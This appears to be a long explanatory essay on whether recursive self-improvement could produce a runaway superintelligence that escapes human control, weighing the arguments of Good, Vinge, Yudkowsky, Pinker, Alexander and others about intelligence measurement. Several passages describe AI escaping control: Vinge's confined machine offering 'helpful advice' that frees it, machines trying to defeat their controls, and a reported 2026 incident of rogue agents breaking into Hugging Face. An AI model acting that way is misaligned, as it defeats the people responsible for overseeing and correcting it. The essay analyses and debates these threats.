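# Can Intelligence Run Out of Control? The Coherence of the Idea and the Case Against a Fast Route to Superintelligence

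## The argument that machine intelligence could run away

The runaway argument starts from the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) can improve AI, and concludes that AI's intelligence will grow explosively and escape human control. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of it since the 1950s. It became the subject of wide public dispute in 2026, after the heads of several AI companies began to say that something like what it describes had started.

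A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some people set the bar much higher. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, describes it as a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help design more capable successors, which then do the same. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term just as broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he includes cases in which people still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains soon die out. In this loose sense, the process has already begun in a small way, since AI has helped write the code for new AI systems. *Intelligence explosion* is a much stronger term. It means very rapid growth of AI capability, driven mainly by AI improving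 AI. This growth need not be infinite. Some mathematical models of it do go to infinity, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality.

### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The classic statement of the argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

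Ord and many others quote the passage but leave out that proviso, where Good moves from a claim about growth to a separate claim about control. Good had already seen the difference six years earlier. In a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a good enough machine went to work on designing a better one, but left open whether the result would be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He still wanted the machine built, and his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He also thought that somebody would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

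Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shared little of Good's optimism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent successors even faster. From the human point of view this would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He called the event a singularity, a point where existing models of the future stop working. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

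Vinge argued that confinement would fail. If you were locked in your house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought strict rules built into the machine's mind would do no better, because they would also make it less able, and competition would favour models without them. But he distinguished a faster mind from a better one. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life and never reach a human insight. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

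Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shifted attention to the size of the returns from self-improvement. He set out his position in late 2008 in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, which Dai and Crowley summarise in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In one of his illustrations, an investor who buys a bond and spends the interest sees their total income grow linearly, but reinvesting the interest in more bonds makes it grow exponentially. On this picture, human brains have improved technology while staying roughly constant themselves, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods would be reinvesting. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, concluded that such a process should either fade quickly or "go FOOM", meaning improve extremely fast. Steady growth between these extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the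 right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them.

Yudkowsky later left the outcome more open. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares an AI that works on itself to a pile of uranium, whose behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If the corresponding number for intelligence is below one, each improvement yields a smaller one and the process fizzles. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up the economy gradually, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy might double every month to every year. If the number is well above one and each round is short, the result is an explosion. The paper calls the question of which case holds an open problem.

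### The argument in six steps

Good's version takes three sentences and moves very quickly. Spelled out, the argument needs at least the following:

1. Intelligence can be greater or smaller. There is some sense in which one system is more intelligent than another, and it applies to machines as well as to people.
2. Intelligence can go well beyond the human level. The cleverest humans are nowhere near a ceiling.
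3. A greater intelligence can build a greater one. Designing AI is itself an intellectual task, so a system that beats people at all such tasks beats them at this one too. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast. Each round of improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems that remain.
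5. No other input holds the process back. Computer chips are the obvious candidate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the loop could keep going on better software alone, with a constant amount of hardware.
6. The result escapes human control.

Good argued for the third step but merely asserted the fourth and fifth, with the word "unquestionably". Most of the later literature is about whether that certainty was justified. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom are the best-known philosophers to have defended him at length.

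Even if each step in this chain has an 80 per cent probability given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a probability of about 26 per cent. The last step may itself involve several steps. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, assumes a superintelligent agent exists and asks what else a fast catastrophe would require. The agent must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and then misuse that control quickly. Luuk thinks the process usually fails at acquiring knowledge, because physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He allows that purely digital routes to power would be much faster.

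But this kind of multiplication can mislead in the other direction, because the third, fourth and fifth steps describe one route to superintelligence and there may be others. The economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, points out that AI is already improving steadily and rapidly, and expects it to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years even if no explosion happens. If he is right, the change would not be sudden if the fourth step failed, but the question of control would still arise and a good part of the worry would remain.

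### Two meanings of "out of control"

The phrase "run out of control" can mean growth that feeds on itself or a system that people can no longer direct. According to the runaway argument, both will happen. They are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

Yudkowsky's uranium pile is a real case of self-reinforcing growth that people kept under control. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from the pile in small stages until the reaction sustained itself. Fermi had said that the neutron level would then keep climbing without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. The pile's *k* was 1.0006, and growth was slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled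 every tenth of a second. Fermi kept control because he understood the process and it was slow enough for him to act. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone understands intelligence that well, and he adds that uranium, unlike an intelligent machine, cannot try to defeat its controls.

A self-feeding process could also cause great harm while people still control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a century of technological progress compressed into a few years. The dangers it lists include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI, whose rulers could have full control of their machines.

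Loss of direction without runaway growth is easier to document. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's technology went rogue and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This can be explained without an intelligence explosion. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, blamed "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and saw no emerging superintelligence in the incident. It is therefore little evidence about the first five steps, but it shows that the sixth can happen without them, at least on a small scale.

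In 1951, Turing considered a case in which machines come to think better than we do but we keep them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

The two meanings are logically distinct but still causally connected. Ord gives several reasons why fast self-improvement would make it harder to keep control. It would probably speed up the development of capabilities more than the research that makes them safe. A single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between successive models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

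### Why the dispute became public in 2026

The people making the claims changed in 2026. In May Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity", and by August Elon Musk and then Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that it had arrived, The Week reported. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The warning was hardly new, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but this time it spread far beyond the usual audience. Prominent researchers backed it, including Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to take off gradually. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s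 human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and "pacing the frontier" became the usual name for deliberately slowing or pausing AI progress.

Whether pacing would help depends on which version of the runaway argument is true. Smith calculates that halving the rate of progress would only delay an intelligence explosion, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent one, and he doesn't believe anyone could bring that about. Vinge reached the same conclusion in 1993, arguing that a law against such machines only ensures that someone else gets them first. Smith treats pacing as a way to delay reaching a threshold beyond which no restraint would work. Ord lists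 measures that would act on the feedback loop itself, such as a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, or enforced pauses at set levels. These would matter after the threshold too if the companies kept to them, which is far from certain.

### Four sceptical verdicts

People reject the runaway argument for very different reasons, and much of the public debate fails to distinguish them. The phrase "fairy tale" in the title of Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* could mean that the idea makes no sense, that it could never come true, or that it probably won't.

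The most radical objection is that the argument is incoherent, and Riemer and Peter come closest to making it. They say the question of whether humans or AI are more intelligent "does not compute", since there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Their target is the comparison between humans and machines, so their objection applies to the runaway argument only if that argument needs a single ladder. If it does, and they are right, its first step fails and it is pointless to ask how fast anything is climbing.

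Someone who calls a runaway *impossible* accepts that the claim makes sense but denies that it could come true. Vinge names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as the respected opponents of machine minds in his day. Penrose is the better example of this position because he holds that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computation can do, which would limit what computers can achieve. Searle denies that running a program is enough for understanding, which leaves open how much a machine without understanding might accomplish.

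The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think a runaway is unlikely. As Smith summarises their case, each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Such evidence can raise or lower the odds of the fourth step, but it could not make an incoherent idea coherent.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues only that an intelligence explosion is *not soon*. He notes, among other things, that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process. *Not soon* is the mildest of the four verdicts and the only one compatible with accepting every step of the argument. The argument's proponents have given this verdict more support than the others, by naming dates. Good's has passed, and Vinge's window closes in 2030. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's timing, but not against the steps of the argument. The cognitive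 scientist Gary Marcus agrees about the timing. He doubts that there will ever be a single moment worth calling the singularity, and says that if there is one, it will not come in this decade. But he also says that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", which denies the sixth step and would need its own defence even if his timing proved right.

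## Whether intelligence is one quantity

The runaway argument depends on the assumption that intelligence can be greater or smaller, because otherwise there would be nothing for a machine to build more of. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has attacked this assumption for years, and did so again in September 2026 after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him on social media to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, dismissing the debate as a spectator sport, and replied in writing.

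Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accuses AI "doomers" of treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolating it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In the passage Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker holds instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems but not others.

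Pinker had explained this view more fully in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball play can be clever or stupid depending on the goal (winning or losing) and the environment (professional or college rules). He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there would be no all-purpose superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

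Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He regards intelligence as a bundle of many abilities, each with its own scale, and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly thinks people wrongly imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He also argues that engineering designs involve trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines at each task. Riemer and Peter similarly deny that humans and machines are climbing a single ladder.

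Suppose a new chatbot does better than the old one in a medical exam, and its makers call it more intelligent. For the runaway argument to work, it must also be better at designing AI, and eventually able to outwit people who want to switch it off. If intelligence is one quantity, these abilities improve together. If it isn't, each needs its own evidence, and we may learn very little about the other two from exam results.

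People often confuse this objection with a different one. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who argues that AI systems are just computers. Arnold summarises one of his premises as the claim that a thing with a mind must have a point of view. Crane may be right about minds, but the runaway argument is about what machines can do. It still works if a machine without a point of view can design a better machine.

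### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that mathematics has already settled the matter. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, has cited the "no free lunch" theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It deals with methods that search through a finite set of options for a good one and never try the same option twice. Let *f* be a function that assigns a value to every option, and let *d* be the list of values that a method finds in its first *m* tries. Then for any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂:

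Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

The sum runs over every possible function *f*. Averaged over all of them, both methods have the same chance of finding any given list of values. Their average scores are therefore also the same under any scoring rule based on the values found, even if one method is cleverly designed and the other is blind guessing.

Wolpert had proved a related result about learning in 1996, and a small case of it is easy to check by hand. A forecaster sees three days of weather, each either wet or dry, and has to predict whether the fourth will be wet or dry. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Each three-day opening occurs in two of them, once followed by a wet day and once by a dry one, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. Every rule therefore scores 8 out of 16, including "same as yesterday", "the opposite of yesterday"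 and "always wet".

The theorem is correct, but the average gives every conceivable world the same weight, and almost all of those worlds are noise. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible 1,000-day sequences of wet and dry days can be shortened by 20 or more symbols, whatever method of abbreviation is used, because there are too few shorter descriptions. The rest have essentially no pattern to learn.

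Our world has patterns, and a learner that expects the kinds that actually occur will do better than one that doesn't. If tomorrow's weather matches today's three times out of four, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 75 per cent of the time, while predicting "the opposite of yesterday" is right 25 per cent of the time. If the no-free-lunch theorem applied to the real world, humans would perform no better than mice or a coin toss, which is false. The runaway argument is about performance in one world with stable laws, and the theorem doesn't rule out large differences there.

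It does support Pinker's weaker claim that no mechanism is best at everything. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved a strong version of this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). If you count every environment that a computer could simulate, no way of behaving beats another in all of them, because you can always invent an environment that rewards one kind of foolish behavior and punishes everything else. But a superintelligence only has to beat people at the tasks people care about, not win in environments like that.

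### Machines larger than humans

Alexander's main reply to Pinker is that the argument doesn't depend on anything philosophically dubious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says machines will at some point become more intelligent than humans. Someone could dispute the word "intelligent" in some obscure sense, but he thinks this would make no difference.

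Alexander supports this with a parody that Ben Garfinkel and eight colleagues published in 2017. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that largeness isn't a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, so "larger than a human" has no clear meaning. Alexander adds similar examples, such as a snake that is many feet long but only a few inches high. A cruise ship is still plainly larger than a person, and Alexander concludes that words like "large" are vague in borderline cases but usable in extreme ones.

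The parody shows that a quality having many dimensions doesn't mean nothing can have more of it. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is possible or likely.

Pinker (2026) has kept his position and continued the dispute at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, gives Pinker the point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks Alexander about machines that are smarter than humans: "Smarter at what?"

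A small example shows when that question needs an answer. Here are three imaginary systems, with the percentage of test problems that each one solves:

| | Translation | Mathematics | Planning | Reading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| System B | 70 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| System C | 95 | 90 | 30 | 40 |

B beats A at everything, and so does C. You can see this without a common unit for translation and planning, and without deciding which matters more. You could replace the translation scores with exam grades, or the mathematics scores with the difficulty of the hardest problem solved, and A would still come last in every column. Mathematicians call this relation *dominance*. When one system dominates another on every ability you care about, "more intelligent" has a clear meaning, even if there is no such thing as an amount of intelligence.

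B and C are harder to compare. C is far ahead in translation and mathematics, and B is ahead in planning and reading images. If all four abilities count equally, C has the higher average, 63.75 against 60. If planning and reading images count double, B has the higher average, 58.3 against 54.2. Neither weighting is more correct, and further testing of the two systems can't determine which to use, so we can't say which system is more intelligent until somebody chooses the weights.

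Humans and current AI systems each outperform the other at some tasks, so Riemer and Peter are right that asking which is more intelligent isn't useful. But calling a system superintelligent means that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This is a claim of dominance, or close to it, and it requires neither a single scale of intelligence nor omniscience. The claim is somewhat vague, since someone has to decide which tasks count and how many exceptions "nearly" allows.

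Aaronson offered Pinker a simpler case in 2022. He admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, and instead imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it might discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson argued that if you added fast copies of other great minds, they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. This case avoids the problem of weights, because the fast Einstein has the same profile of abilities as the slow one and gets more done. It also meets Vinge's point that a very fast dog would still have only a dog's thoughts, since Aaronson starts from a mind that nobody thinks is limited in that way. He allowed that his Einstein would have to wait a very long time, by its own clock, for experimental results. The wait would limit the speed of progress, but the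 comparison would still be meaningful.

Kelly's argument from trade-offs doesn't rule out dominance either. Trade-offs apply when resources are fixed, so a specialised machine will usually beat a general one built with the same budget and technology. Better technology can improve one machine in every respect at once. A modern phone is a worse camera than a modern professional camera, but it is a better camera, calculator and map than most things people could buy for those purposes in 1990. To surpass humans, an AI system wouldn't have to beat every specialised machine, only human brains, which have a fixed size and run on about 20 watts.

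If you want a single number, you can define one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where μ ranges over all computable environments, V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments get much more weight than complicated ones, so the noise that dominates the no-free-lunch average hardly counts. The formula ranks every possible agent on one line, so the idea of a single scale is at least consistent. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter showed that this choice alone can change the ranking drastically, and they called the measure entirely subjective. Here too somebody has to choose the weights, and the formula merely moves that choice to the programming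 language.

### General factors in people and animals

Dominance is a way to compare systems whose abilities we have already measured. The package claim is the stronger claim that a system that improves in one respect will probably improve in others, including ones nobody has tested. The evidence for it comes from statistics.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and described it with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In humans, psychologists call this factor *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in a broad set of tests, so a person can still be good with words and bad with shapes. Alexander points out that Pinker himself has written in defence of *g*.

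But *g* describes differences between people, and putting a mouse, a person and a computer on the same scale is a further step. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggests that bad arguments against *g* primed its defenders to take that step and think of intelligence as something real that lies on a linear scale across species and even machines.

Alexander thinks there is good evidence for the further step. He says researchers have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and in comparisons between species. The idea that chimpanzees are smarter than mice would then be more than human prejudice. He suggests that the general factor may be a simple function of the number of neurons.

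The best of this evidence probably comes from primates. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched the scientific literature for reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception. In *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), they found that species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after correcting for differences such as how much each species had been studied. A single factor accounted for much of the pattern, and it correlated with brain size and with performance in laboratory learning tests. The data are counts of what people happened to see and publish, so they are only a rough guide to what the animals can do.

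The evidence that includes birds is narrower than Alexander implies. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds, but on only two tasks, both of which measured whether an animal could resist an obvious but wrong response. Species with larger brains showed more self-control, but two tests of that one ability can't show that many different abilities rise together.

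Within a single species, the evidence that intelligence is one quantity is weak. In *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020), Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tests and found an average of only 0.185. Earlier studies could still report an impressive general factor because the largest component can account for much of the variation even when the tests are weakly correlated. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, that component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. For five tests and a correlation of 0.185, this is 35 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for five unrelated tests.

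Neuron counts don't give a simple ranking of intelligence either. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2014 that an African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human brain. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. You can still argue that intelligence depends on the number of neurons if you count only those in the cerebral cortex, but then the theory is no longer just about quantity, because where the neurons are and what they do also matter.

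Profiles also cross between species, as they do for systems B and C. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far ahead on learning from others and reading their intentions. A single score for each species would have hidden this difference between the two kinds of problem.

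### A general factor in AI models

AI models have turned out to have a general factor of their own. If the only evidence came from animals, Pinker could accept it and still say that it shows nothing about machines, because the brains of related species have a common origin and a similar layout that AI systems don't share.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected the scores of dozens of publicly available language models on eight standard benchmarks, which test things like general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and simple programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the few dimensions along which the models differ most. The first dimension accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. If all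 eight benchmarks had the same spread and were equally correlated, 80 per cent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.77 between any two of them. That is far higher than the figure for animals, and higher than usual for people.

Alexander cites this study but slightly overstates its result. He says the single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in an AI's scores "on any benchmark", including software engineering. That figure is for all the benchmarks combined, and the factor can explain much less of the variance on a particular one. The programming test also consists of short exercises, which are very different from a software engineer's work.

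David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar pattern in 2024 when they analysed 591 language models and 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor fitted them well. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge and language. Many open models are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models probably provide much less independent information than 591 people would. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that their abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors described the abilities better than one did: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The two studies' results are compatible because a general factor can coexist with narrower ones, as it does in people.

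More recent models also differ in more than their overall level. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer systems and again found one large general dimension. He named the second dimension "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which score high on it. They are relatively good at carrying out long tasks with little supervision, as agents do, and relatively weak at images and mathematics. So two of the best models in the world can differ in the same way as B and C. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model. Alexander compares this score to an IQ.

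The evidence that abilities come as a package is therefore stronger for language models than for animals. A new model that does much better than an old one on several kinds of test will probably do better on most similar tests. Alexander says that translation, poetry and forecasting have improved together, often without special training for each. Pinker's picture of intelligence as a set of separate gadgets gives no particular reason to expect this.

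### What a general factor leaves open

A general factor summarizes correlations between test scores, and it can appear even when no single thing inside each person or model causes all the scores. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, demonstrated this in 1916. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes and that each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Every test will correlate with every other, and the statistics will show a strong general factor, although the mind contains only independent processes.

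Common causes outside the mind can have the same effect. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet will be better readers because they are older. Language models differ in something rather like age, the amount of computing power and data used to train them. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, the general score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training computing power. A large part of the general factor may simply reflect that bigger models are better at most things than small ones.

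Alexander would agree. He thinks AI intelligence is a function of the number of parameters and the amount of training data, much as animal intelligence is a function of neurons. The distinction hardly matters for his prediction, because if more computing power has improved every ability so far, and developers keep adding it, every ability should keep improving. But the distinction matters if developers change their methods. Training a model intensively on mathematics, for example, might raise its mathematics score without improving much else.

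Another limitation is that a general factor can only summarise measured abilities that differ between the systems in the sample. If all current models are equally bad at something, that weakness doesn't affect the correlations, and the general factor looks just as strong as it would without it. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to set and mark. Nobody has a good test for the ability to choose a fruitful research question over several years, which is hard to set as a task and hard to mark.

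A related difficulty is what Alexander calls "spikiness": AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. He accepts that this is true today but expects it to be temporary, because a system that keeps improving should eventually exceed humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. This follows only if every ability keeps rising until it passes the human level. The correlations make that a reasonable guess for abilities that have been rising so far, but they provide very little evidence about an ability that hasn't improved.

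### How much more intelligent?

Some claims about superintelligence require much more than dominance or a correlation. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is hard to know what "1,000 times smarter" could mean.

Temperature is a useful comparison. You can put objects in order from cold to hot without a thermometer. With a Celsius thermometer, you can also say that two differences are equal, such as the change from 10 to 20 degrees and the change from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. To say that one object is twice as hot as another, you need a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as Kelvin.

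Intelligence tests do little more than rank people. Psychologists convert each person's rank into an IQ score, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. On that scale, only about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher, and far fewer people than that are alive. An IQ of 1,000 would be a rank that no population could be large enough to contain, rather than an enormous amount of anything.

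Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* raises this objection against the AI industry. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and has discussed the value of "linearly increasing intelligence". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and extrapolated from there. Both treat equal steps on their scales as equal amounts of intelligence. But children get from preschool to high school through a series of changes that happen to come in a certain order, and nobody has shown that those changes measure a distance along one dimension.

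The essay also considers defining intelligence by the money it earns, which would give it a real unit. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. But a system's value in money depends on what people will pay for it, and that can change overnight while the system stays the same.

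These criticisms are right about the numbers, but they don't justify the title's conclusion that intelligence isn't a quantity in any sense. To call one system more intelligent than another, we only need to be able to rank them. For particular tasks, there are also good units. One system can translate a page in a thousandth of the time that another takes, or make a tenth as many errors. Chess ratings have a well-defined meaning too, since a lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one that the weaker player scores, whether or not a substance called "chess power" exists.

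### Which form of the objection survives

The objection that intelligence is not one quantity does not show that the runaway argument is incoherent. One system can be better than another at every task that matters, and "superintelligence" means a system that is better than us in roughly that way. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless holds for today's systems, which are better than us at some tasks and worse at others, but not for a superintelligence.

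The third step of the runaway argument, where a greater intelligence builds a still greater one, also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires only a system that is better at AI research than its makers, whatever its other abilities. But AI research is a mixture of abilities, including programming, designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth testing. A system that is superb at programming but poor at judging ideas would fit Pinker's description of a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and it might not start the feedback loop at all.

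Pinker's objection works best as a demand for separate evidence of each ability. A rise in benchmark scores is evidence about the tasks in the benchmarks and, because of the general factor, fairly good evidence about similar tasks. It is weaker evidence that a machine can do AI research without human help, and weaker still that the machine could defeat human attempts to control it, because that depends on what the machine tries to do and how people respond. Someone who argues that a machine will of course escape because it is far more intelligent than us is using one word for several abilities and skipping the step that most needs an argument.

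A second problem remains with the word "explosion". If we can only rank models by intelligence, we can say that each model is better than the last, but not that the improvements are getting larger. Suppose that developers multiply their resources by ten every two years. On Altman's logarithmic scale, intelligence then rises in a straight line, one step every two years. If we measured intelligence by the resources themselves, the same history would be exponential growth. To say whether AI progress is speeding up, we first have to choose a measure whose units mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

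## What sudden growth means and how it is measured

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens named three kinds of scale, and temperature can be measured on each. A ranking from cold to hot is an *ordinal* scale. Celsius is an *interval* scale because its steps are equal, and Kelvin is a *ratio* scale because it also has a true zero.

A ranking of AI models can't show that the improvements are getting larger, because that requires a scale with equal intervals. Percentage growth rates, "orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) and the claim that a machine could be "1,000 times smarter" than people require a scale with a true zero as well.

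Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on a complete ranking of AI systems, it would be very unclear which numbers to attach to the ranks. The shape of any growth curve depends on those numbers. He thinks this problem is much less widely recognised than the disagreement over what intelligence is.

### The same progress on three scales

A quantity that doubles every year can be recorded directly or by counting the doublings, which is the same as taking its logarithm to base 2. It could also be measured by a test whose score equals x/(x + 32), where x is the quantity.

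| Year | Quantity | Doublings so far | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 97% |

The quantity grows exponentially, the number of doublings rises in a straight line, and the test score rises steeply in the middle and then levels off. Reports about the same machines could therefore describe an explosion, steady progress or a plateau, depending on the measure they use.

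Chess ratings work like the count of doublings. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. Some papers describe progress in chess AI as merely linear, but could equally call it exponential.

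In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance. Two of his examples are Elo ratings in chess and Go, but those gains look linear because the ratings are logarithmic. He also cites weather prediction and protein folding, which don't use Elo ratings, so his argument doesn't depend on the games alone.

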